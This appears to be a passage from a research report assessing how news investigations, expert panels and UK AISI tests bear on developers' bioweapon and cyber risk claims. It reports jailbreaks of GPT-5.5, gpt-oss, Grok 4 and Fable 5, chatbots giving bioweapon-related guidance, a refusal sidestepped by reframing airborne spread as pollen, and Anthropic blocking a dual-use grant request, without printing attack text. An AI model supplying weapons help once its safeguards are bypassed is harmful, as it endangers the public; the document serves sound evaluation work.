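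These percentages measure how often the models complied, and only one expert checked the quality of the answers. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. She found that many individual steps seemed correct and some were technically advanced, but they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. She also said anyone could find the same information with Google.

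OpenAI had rated o4-mini and the gpt-oss models below High in biology, so an answer that gave a novice a workable route to a weapon would have been strong evidence against that rating. Batalis's description roughly fits what one would expect from a model below High. But ten answers are too few to rule out a more dangerous one among the rest, and all ten came from a downloadable model. NBC News reported no expert review of the answers from o4-mini or GPT-5-mini, the two jailbroken models that people could use in ChatGPT.

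Seth Donoughe of SecureBio was more worried. He said carrying out an attack remained a major challenge, but that an expert with infinite patience was more useful than no expert.

In its reply, OpenAI described its safeguards but didn't address the quality of the answers. It said that asking for help with mass harm violated its policies, that it might ban people who did so repeatedly, and that it was constantly refining its models.

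### The New York Times and seven experts

In April 2026, The New York Times published *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, for which scientists gave reporters more than a dozen of their conversations with chatbots. Some of the scientists had tested models for AI companies. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Google's Deep Research tool had given another scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. This scientist said the instructions weren't entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

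David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, described an attack plan that a chatbot gave him while he was testing it for its developer before release. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot, so readers cannot compare his account with what the developer said about the model.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack, because they often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus.

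Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that amateurs could do much with a chatbot's help. He compared making a virus to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. But he worried about what experienced people might do with AI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google's biologists had looked at Esvelt's Gemini conversations, which came from an earlier model, and considered the information public and harmless. Google added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus instructions. That suggests it saw at least some risk in answering them.

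Esvelt thought a biologist could fairly easily adapt one of Claude's answers to harm people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, saying there was an enormous difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act. In another conversation, ChatGPT refused to model how biological material would spread through the air, but then modeled how pollen would spread over a large city. OpenAI said this did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

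The experts may have disagreed less than their quotations suggest. Kuhn was talking about skilled biologists, and Palacios was sceptical only about amateurs. Both could be right, in which case the transcripts would provide little evidence about OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices. The Times didn't report how many of the seven thought a novice could use the answers.

### The Wall Street Journal and real users

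The Wall Street Journal's investigation, published on 25 July 2026, apparently concerned real users rather than testers. Pearl (2026) reports in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". The Journal attributed this verdict to "people familiar with the matter", and the number of experts and their grading method are not public. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that the experts thought an attacker could use some of the answers to cause mass casualties.

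OpenAI employees reportedly thought that a high school biology student could follow some of the instructions. But some users got more detailed answers than others, according to 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술*, an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. No one has established whether the users were planning attacks or testing the chatbot, although one talked about harming relatives.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. It banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. The company said it refers such cases to the police when it considers the danger credible.

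A large share of the questions were about poisons, but OpenAI's framework is about harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. An accurate recipe for a poison could help someone commit murder without enabling harm on that scale. Accurate answers about spreading a pathogen would be much more relevant to the framework, but nobody has said how many of the "deadly accurate" exchanges were about that.

The bans are some evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works, but some of these users already had their answers before the company found them, and outsiders don't know how many others it missed. Constantin reports that by 2024, OpenAI's own tests had shown that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT.

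The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also relays the investigation's claim that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered its risk rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers. Evidence that novices were getting accurate instructions would support OpenAI's precautionary High rating at launch and count against a later decision to treat the model as less dangerous. It isn't clear whether the rating OpenAI lowered was its formal classification under the framework.

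In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on real misuse of its own models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed it before release. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he calls its findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. A named reviewer is better than anonymous sources, but readers still saw only the cases Anthropic chose to publish.

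In one of those cases, a researcher asked for help with a grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic blocked the request, although such research can help with vaccines. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the company's admission that beneficial and harmful uses are often difficult to tell apart.

### What can an expert judge by reading an answer?

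An expert who calls an answer dangerous may mean any of several things, and some are much easier to judge than others.

| Criterion | What the expert has to decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Would each step work as written? | Some mistakes show up only in a laboratory |
| Completeness | Is anything missing? | Experts fill in gaps without noticing |
| Availability | Could the user easily find this elsewhere? | The expert has to search, not guess |
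| Hard steps | Does the answer help with the parts that usually defeat people? | Experts disagree about which parts those are |
| User | Who could carry out the instructions? | Experts have to imagine someone with far less skill |

"Deadly accurate" describes only accuracy. The companies' objection that the Times' conversations had too little detail concerns completeness, and Google's reply that the information was public concerns availability. None of the five criteria depends on whether a conversation came from an earlier model. If the answer was dangerous, the developer had released a model that gave dangerous answers, even if it later replaced that model.

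The hard steps are especially difficult to assess from a transcript, because an expert can tell whether a chatbot's answer mentions them but not whether the advice would enable a particular person to complete them.

OpenAI has its own scale for biological content. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a green level for basic science, which the model can usually share, and a yellow level for information that could be dangerous but may have legitimate uses, which the model typically discusses only in general terms. A scale like this is useful for deciding what to block, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether an answer is correct, so a detailed answer full of mistakes could still count as sensitive.

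### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 12 steps for producing and spreading a pathogen. A newspaper shows the answer to a virologist and an engineer who used to run a vaccine factory. They agree that ten steps are correct, one contains a mistake and one is too vague to follow. They score the answer on each criterion from 1 (least dangerous) to 5 (most dangerous).

| Criterion | Virologist | Engineer |
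|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 4 |
| Completeness | 4 | 2 |
| Hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 1 |
| Help with the hard steps | 4 | 1 |
| Usable by the person asking | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 9 |

The vague step is producing the pathogen in quantity. The virologist thinks a persistent user could work it out, but the engineer remembers trained staff struggling with a similar step for months and considers it the hardest part of the job. The virologist thinks getting a first small sample is harder, and the chatbot explains that step well.

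They also disagree about what it means for information to be public. The virologist spent an afternoon finding the ten correct steps in five papers, so she thinks the chatbot saved the user a lot of work. The engineer points out that all five papers are free to read.

Finally, the virologist imagines a graduate student who would notice the mistake when an experiment failed, while the engineer imagines someone who has never worked in a laboratory. If the newspaper had told them both to assume a novice, as OpenAI's threshold does, the virologist might have lowered her last score to 1 or 2. She would probably have kept her score for the hard steps, because there she and the engineer disagree about how weapons production works.

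Both experts are being careful and honest, but a newspaper that called only the virologist would report that the answer was alarming, while a company that called only the engineer would reply that it was harmless.

*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in web security. Two experts scored 192 answers in which models had analysed malicious web code. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.80 on whether the model had correctly identified what the code was for, but only 0.24 on whether its reasoning was complete. Their differences were mostly small, with the two scores on each criterion within one point of each other for 99.5% of the answers. Experts assessing weapons advice might differ more, because they also have to guess what a user could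 do with it.

*HelpBench* (2026) compared an automated grader with human graders on advice about privacy, safety and security. Their scores correlated at 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on how well the answer delivered the advice, which is more subjective. So a panel is probably more reliable when it judges an answer accurate than when it judges one dangerous.

### Problems with the published reviews

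The Times' transcripts came from scientists who chose to share them, and Esvelt has warned about the dangers of synthetic biology for years. Suppose a scientist held 200 conversations and shared the 12 most alarming. All seven experts might find all 12 dangerous even if the other 188 were harmless. The transcripts would still show that a chatbot can give a dangerous answer, but they couldn't be used to estimate how often it does. The Journal's conversations had a different bias, because they were ones that OpenAI or somebody else had noticed.

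Nothing indicates that any of the reviewers were unaware that a chatbot had written the text. An expert who already fears AI may find a passage more sinister when it comes from ChatGPT than when it comes from a textbook, while a sceptic may assume that the chatbot made it up. Another problem is that Google's reviewers were judging their own employer's product.

Nobody published a comparison with web search either. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that most red-teaming reports don't measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools, so readers can't tell how much the model added. The same criticism applies to Google's claim that the information in Esvelt's conversations was already public. "Public" might mean a web page that anyone could find in a minute, or 40 papers that only a specialist could combine. A newspaper or a company could test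 this fairly cheaply by giving a student the same questions, a search engine and a few hours.

In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to extract a lethal toxin for a terrorist attack. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had asked for information that was already online. The case shows that people accused of planning attacks use chatbots, but it doesn't show whether he got any further than he would have with an ordinary search engine.

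All three news organisations had a good reason to withhold technical details. NBC News also withheld its jailbreak, because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it in several models. But all three organisations could have published more about the grading, such as the questions they asked the experts, each expert's scores, and whether the experts had a novice or a trained biologist in mind. These details would not have helped an attacker. Google could have published the same details about its internal review.

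### Blind grading and uplift experiments

A newspaper could fix several of these problems by asking five or six experts from different fields to grade a mix of texts, some from the chatbot and others from people who had answered the same questions using a search engine. An editor would first put all the texts into the same format and remove any sign of who wrote them. If the experts rated both kinds about equally dangerous, the "already public" defence would look strong.

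The set should also include some texts with deliberate mistakes. If an expert called these accurate, readers could discount that expert's other verdicts. Fort used the same idea when testing small models on corrected FreeBSD code.

Each expert should score every criterion separately before discussing the texts. If six experts all rated an answer as accurate but split three to three on whether a novice could use it, readers would learn much more than from two opposing quotations.

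Vaccaro and colleagues would also measure what people can do with a model's help. They recommend at least three conditions: people using ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people using the model. Their main measure is an uplift ratio, the average performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If people score 20% without the model and 30% with it, the ratio is 1.5. If the model alone scores 35%, people using it are doing worse than it does by itself, and better user training or a better interface might raise the ratio.

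The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. An increase from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, while an increase from 20% to 60% gives a ratio of only 3, even though it adds ten times as many people who succeed.

When nobody in the group without the model succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability and call for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, however, an infinite ratio can arise by chance. If ten people work with the model, ten work without it, and only one of the twenty succeeds, there is a 50% chance that the successful person had the model even if it made no difference. A small study should therefore report the number of successes as well as the ratio.

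Vaccaro and colleagues want larger studies, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They suggest choosing the smallest effect that would be worrying and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The laboratory trial with 153 novices had well under a 95% chance of detecting modest effects. They also say a developer should have to show that any effect is smaller than a limit it set in advance, rather than treat the lack of a significant difference as proof of safety.

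Few past studies come close to this standard. Of the nine public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four don't give the number of participants and only one, by OpenAI, released its data. Anthropic twice measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One study found a statistically significant ratio of 2.1, and the other a ratio of 1.5 that was not significant. Differences in the participants or grading, or chance, could explain the gap.

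On the same kind of task, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those who used only the internet, and the difference was significant. Yet NBC News reports that neither group produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties.

These experiments also need expert graders, because in most of the studies on the list the participants wrote plans or answered questions, and somebody had to score the results. The graders face the same disagreements about completeness and hard steps as the newspapers' experts. But they can more easily work blind, and the group without the model provides the missing comparison with web search.

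Uplift experiments also have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring how similar two tasks are, for example in complexity and required expertise, and then checking whether results on one predict results on the other. This would help researchers choose between harmless tasks, but they would still have to assume that the pattern holds for weapons.

### Laboratory checks

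Testing a model's suggestions in a laboratory can settle some arguments about accuracy. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports results from software, although its abstract describes DNA synthesis and protein tests and concludes that selected designs "can be physically realized". Biosafety rules kept the team from synthesising the hazardous proteins.

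The researchers asked GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to design DNA sequences for two viral proteins. The sequences from GPT-5.5 and Gemini encoded exactly the intended proteins, and DeepSeek's protein was about 95% similar. Software predicted that the proteins would have plausible structures. In a separate test, software predicted that some altered viral proteins suggested by GPT-5.5 would bind more strongly to the molecules on cells that viruses attach to.

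The sequence comparison is good evidence of accuracy, because a computer can reliably work out which protein a stretch of DNA encodes. The binding predictions are much weaker evidence, because a virus needs more than strong binding to spread well. Even a successful laboratory test of a protein would have covered only a small part of the work of making a virus, let alone a weapon.

The team also reports that the models guided a simulated user with no biological background to a complete plan. The researchers playing this user knew what a good answer looked like, and a real novice might have asked a worse question or given up.

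The jailbreak results in the same study depend on an AI grader, GPT-4o. On 100 specialised biology tasks, the team's attacks succeeded on 60% with GPT-5.5 and 26% with Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had up to 18 attempts at each task, and the task counted as a success if GPT-4o labelled any one answer dangerous. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled 2% of harmless answers dangerous, 18 independent attempts would produce a false success on about 30% of tasks. Grading errors could therefore largely account for the Claude result, though the GPT-5.5 result would be harder to explain that way.

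Testing a model's instructions on a harmless organism would be safer and more informative. Experienced biologists could find out whether the steps work by following them exactly, but they would have to resist correcting small mistakes out of habit. Novices wouldn't know how to correct them, so researchers would need both groups to tell bad instructions from good ones that beginners can't follow.

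## Did outsiders test the same system?

A dangerous answer or a high score counts against a developer's claim only if it came from the system the claim was about. Outsiders often test something slightly different from what the developer assessed, and sometimes neither side realises it. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI broke the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, but it couldn't check the version OpenAI later sold.

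### What makes up the system

A name such as "GPT-5.5" covers several parts, most of which can change while the name stays the same. One part is the system prompt, which users rarely see and which contains instructions that the developer or a business customer places before the user's message.

| Part | How it may differ from what the developer assessed | Can a user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The developer tested an earlier one, or has updated the model since | Only if the developer sells fixed, labelled versions |
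| Model size | One product name covers several models | Usually, but an app may switch models by itself |
| Reasoning setting | The default is lower than in the developer's tests | Usually |
| System prompt | The app has one and the programming interface doesn't | Rarely |
| Tools | The developer's testers had web search or a debugger | Mostly |
| Filters | The developer turned them off to measure capability | Only when they block something |
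| Account type | Verified professionals face fewer restrictions | Partly |

Someone who says they tested GPT-5.5 might mean any of three systems: the main model, GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.5 Pro. Instant is a separate model, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* calls the main model GPT-5.5 Thinking to avoid confusion. Pro is the main model with extra computing power, which lets it work on a problem along several lines at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company generally treats the main model's safety results as strong evidence about Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra power could affect the risk. Users also don't always choose which model they get. In NBC News's testing, ChatGPT moved free users to a smaller model after a few messages.

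Developers also update models without renaming them, so a score published at launch may no longer describe the current product. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for instance, lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones, it uses the latest versions of the older models and warns that their scores may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

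Two people who use the same snapshot on the same day can still get different answers. OpenAI blocks ordinary GPT-5.5 users from some advanced hacking work, such as large-scale searches for software flaws, but allows it for security professionals who have verified their identity. A tester with a verified account could mistake this permitted help for a failure of the safeguards.

Testing can change the system being tested. OpenAI may move an account to stricter filters after suspicious activity, so a researcher who spends two weeks asking about hacking could face stronger safeguards at the end than at the start, while other customers notice no change.

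### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude had got worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and two related products. The changes did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, so a researcher testing the same models through the API would not have seen these problems.

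On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning setting from high to medium, because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the tool appeared to freeze. Anthropic told users about the change, but most kept the new default. It restored the high setting as the default on 7 April.

A bug introduced on 26 March had already made things worse. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the tool cleared it again at every turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, then withdrew it on 20 April when one of its tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

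The changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems at first. It had tested the new prompt internally for several weeks and found nothing wrong. It took more than a week to track down the bug, partly because an unrelated experiment on its servers made the bug harder to reproduce. If Anthropic needed that long with full access to the code, an outsider who saw a score fall between March and April would have had little chance of explaining it.

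The complaints were about programming, but a test run in Claude Code during those weeks could also have understated the models' hacking ability. The published score would then have been misleading even though the tester had recorded the correct model name.

### How much does each part matter?

Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to separate the causes of one difference in behaviour. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, they gave models posts from online forums, each with a comment that challenged the post, and counted how often the model chose not to reply. For posts from a Reddit forum about building computers, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to reply 32% of the time and Opus 4.7 declined 7% of the time, both running in Claude Code.

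Although the paper's introduction attributes this entire 25-point gap to the change of model, its appendix attributes only a tenth of the gap to it.

| Part | Contribution to the gap | Equivalent in a sample of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | About 2.5 points | 1 response |
| Tool software | About 12.5 points | 5 responses |
| Default system prompt | About 10 points | 4 responses |

Each sample has about 40 responses, so the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, which is larger than any of the three contributions. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have statistically distinguished the contributions from one another, though the order stayed consistent when they repeated the comparison twice.

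Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this split. Opus 4.7 declined 7% of the time in Claude Code and 8% through the API without the tool or its prompt, so the tool and prompt together made almost no difference for that model on this forum. They may affect Opus 4.6 more, or the split may be mostly noise.

Larger samples provide better evidence that the tool matters. In one experiment, the same snapshot of Opus 4.7 either saw the challenging comment or was told only that somebody had replied. It declined to reply more often in Claude Code than through the API when it saw the comment (51% versus 41%), but less often when it didn't (20% versus 35%).

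Changing the model can also change the results substantially. Through the API, GPT-5.4 declined 13% of the time across nine forums and GPT-5.5 declined 41%. The difference was 3 percentage points on the computer-building forum and 50 on another, so a tester couldn't have predicted one model's rate from the other's.

These percentages are weak evidence about safeguards, because deciding whether to answer a forum comment is very different from deciding whether to help with a weapon. But a safety tester who changes the model and the tool at the same time will have the same difficulty explaining the result.

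In the same study, Claude Code returned errors when the researchers sent it too many requests at once, and their software recorded those errors as decisions not to reply. They noticed and reran the test more slowly. A safety tester who missed this problem could report that a model had refused a dangerous request that it never received.

### UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5

Before releasing GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, OpenAI gave UK AISI two checkpoints (snapshots saved during or after training) to test for hacking ability. One was representative of the launch version, and the other refused fewer hacking requests.

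On UK AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. With five attempts at each task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks. It also completed a 32-step attack on an undefended, simulated company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

These tests show what someone could do with GPT-5.5 if its safeguards didn't interfere. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's caution that the results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in cybersecurity, so the results didn't contradict that classification.

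UK AISI also tested the safeguards. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI tried to check the final version, but a configuration problem in the version it received kept it from confirming whether the fixes worked.

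OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to UK AISI's jailbreak before releasing the model. The jailbreak is strong evidence about the safeguards UK AISI attacked but much weaker evidence about the released ones, so a reader can't conclude whether the released model was vulnerable to this attack.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* blurs this distinction. It says the configuration problem was in the deployed version, which would suggest that customers had a faulty product, but OpenAI says it was in the version provided to UK AISI. The article also reports the result under a heading about a jailbreak that bypassed every safeguard, which predated the final fixes.

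OpenAI had other evidence that its fixes worked. It had run separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the hacking safeguards, and it reports that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks it had verified from those campaigns. But it doesn't say whether it retested UK AISI's jailbreak. A filter can also block a known attack but miss a slightly altered one, so it matters that the people who found the attack get to try again.

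With a working copy of the final version, UK AISI could probably have checked within a day whether its jailbreak still worked, because rerunning a jailbreak takes far less time than inventing one. OpenAI released the model without that check and disclosed this. Its Safety Advisory Group had concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but outsiders can't use UK AISI's test to confirm or refute that conclusion.

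GPT-5.5's success against FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks that summer is some reassurance about the released model, but no substitute for the missing test.

### A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview

After UK AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint of the model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer checkpoint did better than the earlier one.

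| Model and source of the result | Company network | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card | 1 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI's first post | 2 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI's May post | 3 of 10 | No result given |

The improvement on the company network could be luck. The two Mythos checkpoints succeeded in nine of their 20 attempts. Given that total, if they were equally good, the newer one would have had about an 18% chance of doing at least this well. The result on the industrial control system is more convincing, because no model had completed that simulation before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what leading models can do.

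GPT-5.5's score on the company network also rose from one success to three across documents published within a few weeks of each other. Extra attempts, a different checkpoint or a change in the setup could each explain this. With only ten attempts, though, a difference of one or two successes means little.

A developer bases its determination on the snapshots it tested. If a later snapshot is much stronger, the determination can become out of date even if it was right at the time. An outsider who gets a higher score from the newer snapshot hasn't shown that the original tests were poor. But the developer needs to decide whether the improvement is large enough to require new tests, and customers may not know about the update.

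### When the developer's version looked better

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Epoch AI, which had created the test with funding from OpenAI, ran it on the released o3 in April 2025 and found that the model solved about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested innocent explanations for the difference in scores. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and the two had used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch AI. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested the December version on a different set of puzzles, then said OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use. OpenAI's December results had also included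 a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but the 25% got most of the attention.

OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for the system it tested, but customers couldn't buy that system. Anyone who assumed the announcement described the coming product would have expected too much.

In April 2025, Meta advertised a score that put its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed in its announcement that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

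The same kind of mismatch can matter for a safety claim, though neither case was about danger. If a developer is checking whether its model is dangerous, testing a stronger version than it plans to sell is cautious, because a low score for the stronger version is good evidence that the weaker one is also below the threshold. But if a developer measured refusals on a version specially tuned to refuse, much as Meta tested one tuned for conversation, and then released a different version, customers would get a less careful model than they would expect from the published score.

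If an outsider gets a lower capability score than the developer did, that does not necessarily mean the safety assessment was wrong. A finding that the released model refuses less often than the developer reported is more serious, provided both tests used the same requests and filters.

### How old are the models in published research?

Academic researchers often take months to publish, and developers may release several new models in that time. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far behind this leaves the literature. They searched more than 112,000 papers published since 2022 and found 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing.

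They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. The strongest models improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so that gap is roughly ten months of progress.

That figure depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Few papers give a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. For the 746 papers in the analysis that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three and a half months of progress. Researchers who reported dates may have been more careful than most in other ways, including in their choice of model, so 3.52 may be too low for the literature as a whole.

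Under every assumption tested, the typical paper was behind and the gap was growing, by about four points a year in the main estimate.

Many papers also leave out the details a reader would need to work out which system the researchers tested.

| Detail | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Date of the test, in the full text | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 2.2% |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 21.2% |
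| Whether the model had tools, in the full text | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied, in the full text | 1.2% |

The figures on reasoning and tools cover only papers whose models had those features. Gringras and Salahshoor used an AI model to read the papers and could get the full text of only about a quarter of them, so the exact percentages are uncertain. About half the abstracts included conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

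Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a result from a model behind the frontier can still be correct, but it supports narrower conclusions. An old model's failure on a biology test is poor evidence that current models would fail, so outdated capability results tend to be falsely reassuring. Outdated safeguard results may be falsely alarming, because the developer may have blocked the jailbreak long before the paper appears.

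VERSIO-AI, a proposed 13-item checklist, asks researchers to report the exact model version, how and when they used it, the reasoning setting and effort, the tools, scaffold and prompts, and the number of runs. It also asks for the intended scope of their conclusions, such as the best models available or only cheaper ones. Under the proposal, journals would reject papers that omit the version, the intended scope or the reasoning setting, which most authors could supply in about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification instead calls for rejecting papers that omit the version or the test date, and the two rules have not yet been reconciled.

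The date of a safeguard test seems essential because refusal rates can change within weeks, as Gemini's did on SecureBio's BioTIER test. The checklist is for capability tests and has no item specifically about filters or account restrictions. A safeguard tester should report those too, including any warnings the account received.

### When is "that was an older version" a good answer?

Developers often reply to a bad result by saying it came from an older model, as Google did when The New York Times asked about conversations with Gemini. This is a good answer if people can no longer use the older version and the developer can show that the problem is gone.

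Suppose a university team reports that a jailbreak worked on 80 of 100 dangerous requests. The developer then withdraws that model, tries the same jailbreak 100 times on its replacement and gets no dangerous answers. The jailbreak's true success rate on similar requests is now probably no more than about 3%. The team may find another jailbreak that works, but its published result no longer describes the risk from the current product.

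A developer's answer to an outside test is much weaker if the developer only says that the new model is better. Safeguards can get worse between versions, so the developer needs to rerun the test. It should test the version customers use, with the same filters and default settings.

A developer's safety claims about a model matter for as long as people can use it, so replying that outsiders tested an older version is a bad answer if that version is still on sale. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, and companies often keep selling old models because customers have built products around them. On 21 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Zhang and colleagues could still use Opus 4.6, and Claude Code gave them that version when they asked for "opus" without a version number. OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.4 a month after it released GPT-5.5.

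Findings about capability also apply differently to newer models than findings about safeguards. If outsiders show that an old model can give novices substantial help, its more capable replacement probably can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed that ability. Replacing the model may therefore increase the danger. If the developer relies on better safeguards in the new model, it is making a separate claim that needs its own test.

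Withdrawing a model may protect the public, but it doesn't make the developer's original claim about it true. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models.

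## What happens after a contradicting result is published?

After outsiders reported problems with xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, both models got new filters within weeks. Neither company publicly withdrew a formal determination. xAI hadn't published one for Grok 4, and Anthropic argued that the finding about Fable 5 was consistent with what it had said at launch. The US government also stepped in on Fable 5, and the model went offline for almost three weeks.

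### From private report to retest

A careful tester tells the developer about a jailbreak before telling anyone else. The developer reproduces the problem and changes something, and the tester tries again. The tester then publishes the result without the details that would help an attacker.

The process can fail at any step. Moonshot didn't answer Mindgard's emails until the BBC called, and UK AISI was never able to confirm OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.5. Without a retest, outsiders can't tell whether a fix would also stop a slightly altered attack.

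The developer may also deny that there is anything to fix. After a researcher posted a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method wasn't a jailbreak because it only got the model past its refusals. The company said a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines a jailbreak more broadly, as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and counts trained refusals among those safeguards. By that definition the researcher had found a jailbreak, although it may have been harmless.

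### Grok 4

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 10–11 July | An anonymous tester gets detailed answers about chemical weapons and other dangerous subjects |
| 14 July | SplxAI, a security company, publishes its own tests |
| 15 July | The anonymous tester notices new filters |
| 16 July | The tester speaks to a member of xAI's safety staff |
| 20 August | Date on xAI's model card for Grok 4 |

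The anonymous tester's post, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), describes asking Grok nearly direct questions. The tester didn't count how often Grok refused, and no expert checked the answers. The post is therefore weak evidence about how much Grok would help an attacker, but much better evidence that the safeguards were poor, since a well-protected model should refuse a nearly direct question about a nerve agent.

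SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025) also reported that the model failed most of the safety tests without added protection. SplxAI had a commercial interest in this finding, because it sells a product that it said raised the model's score to 98%.

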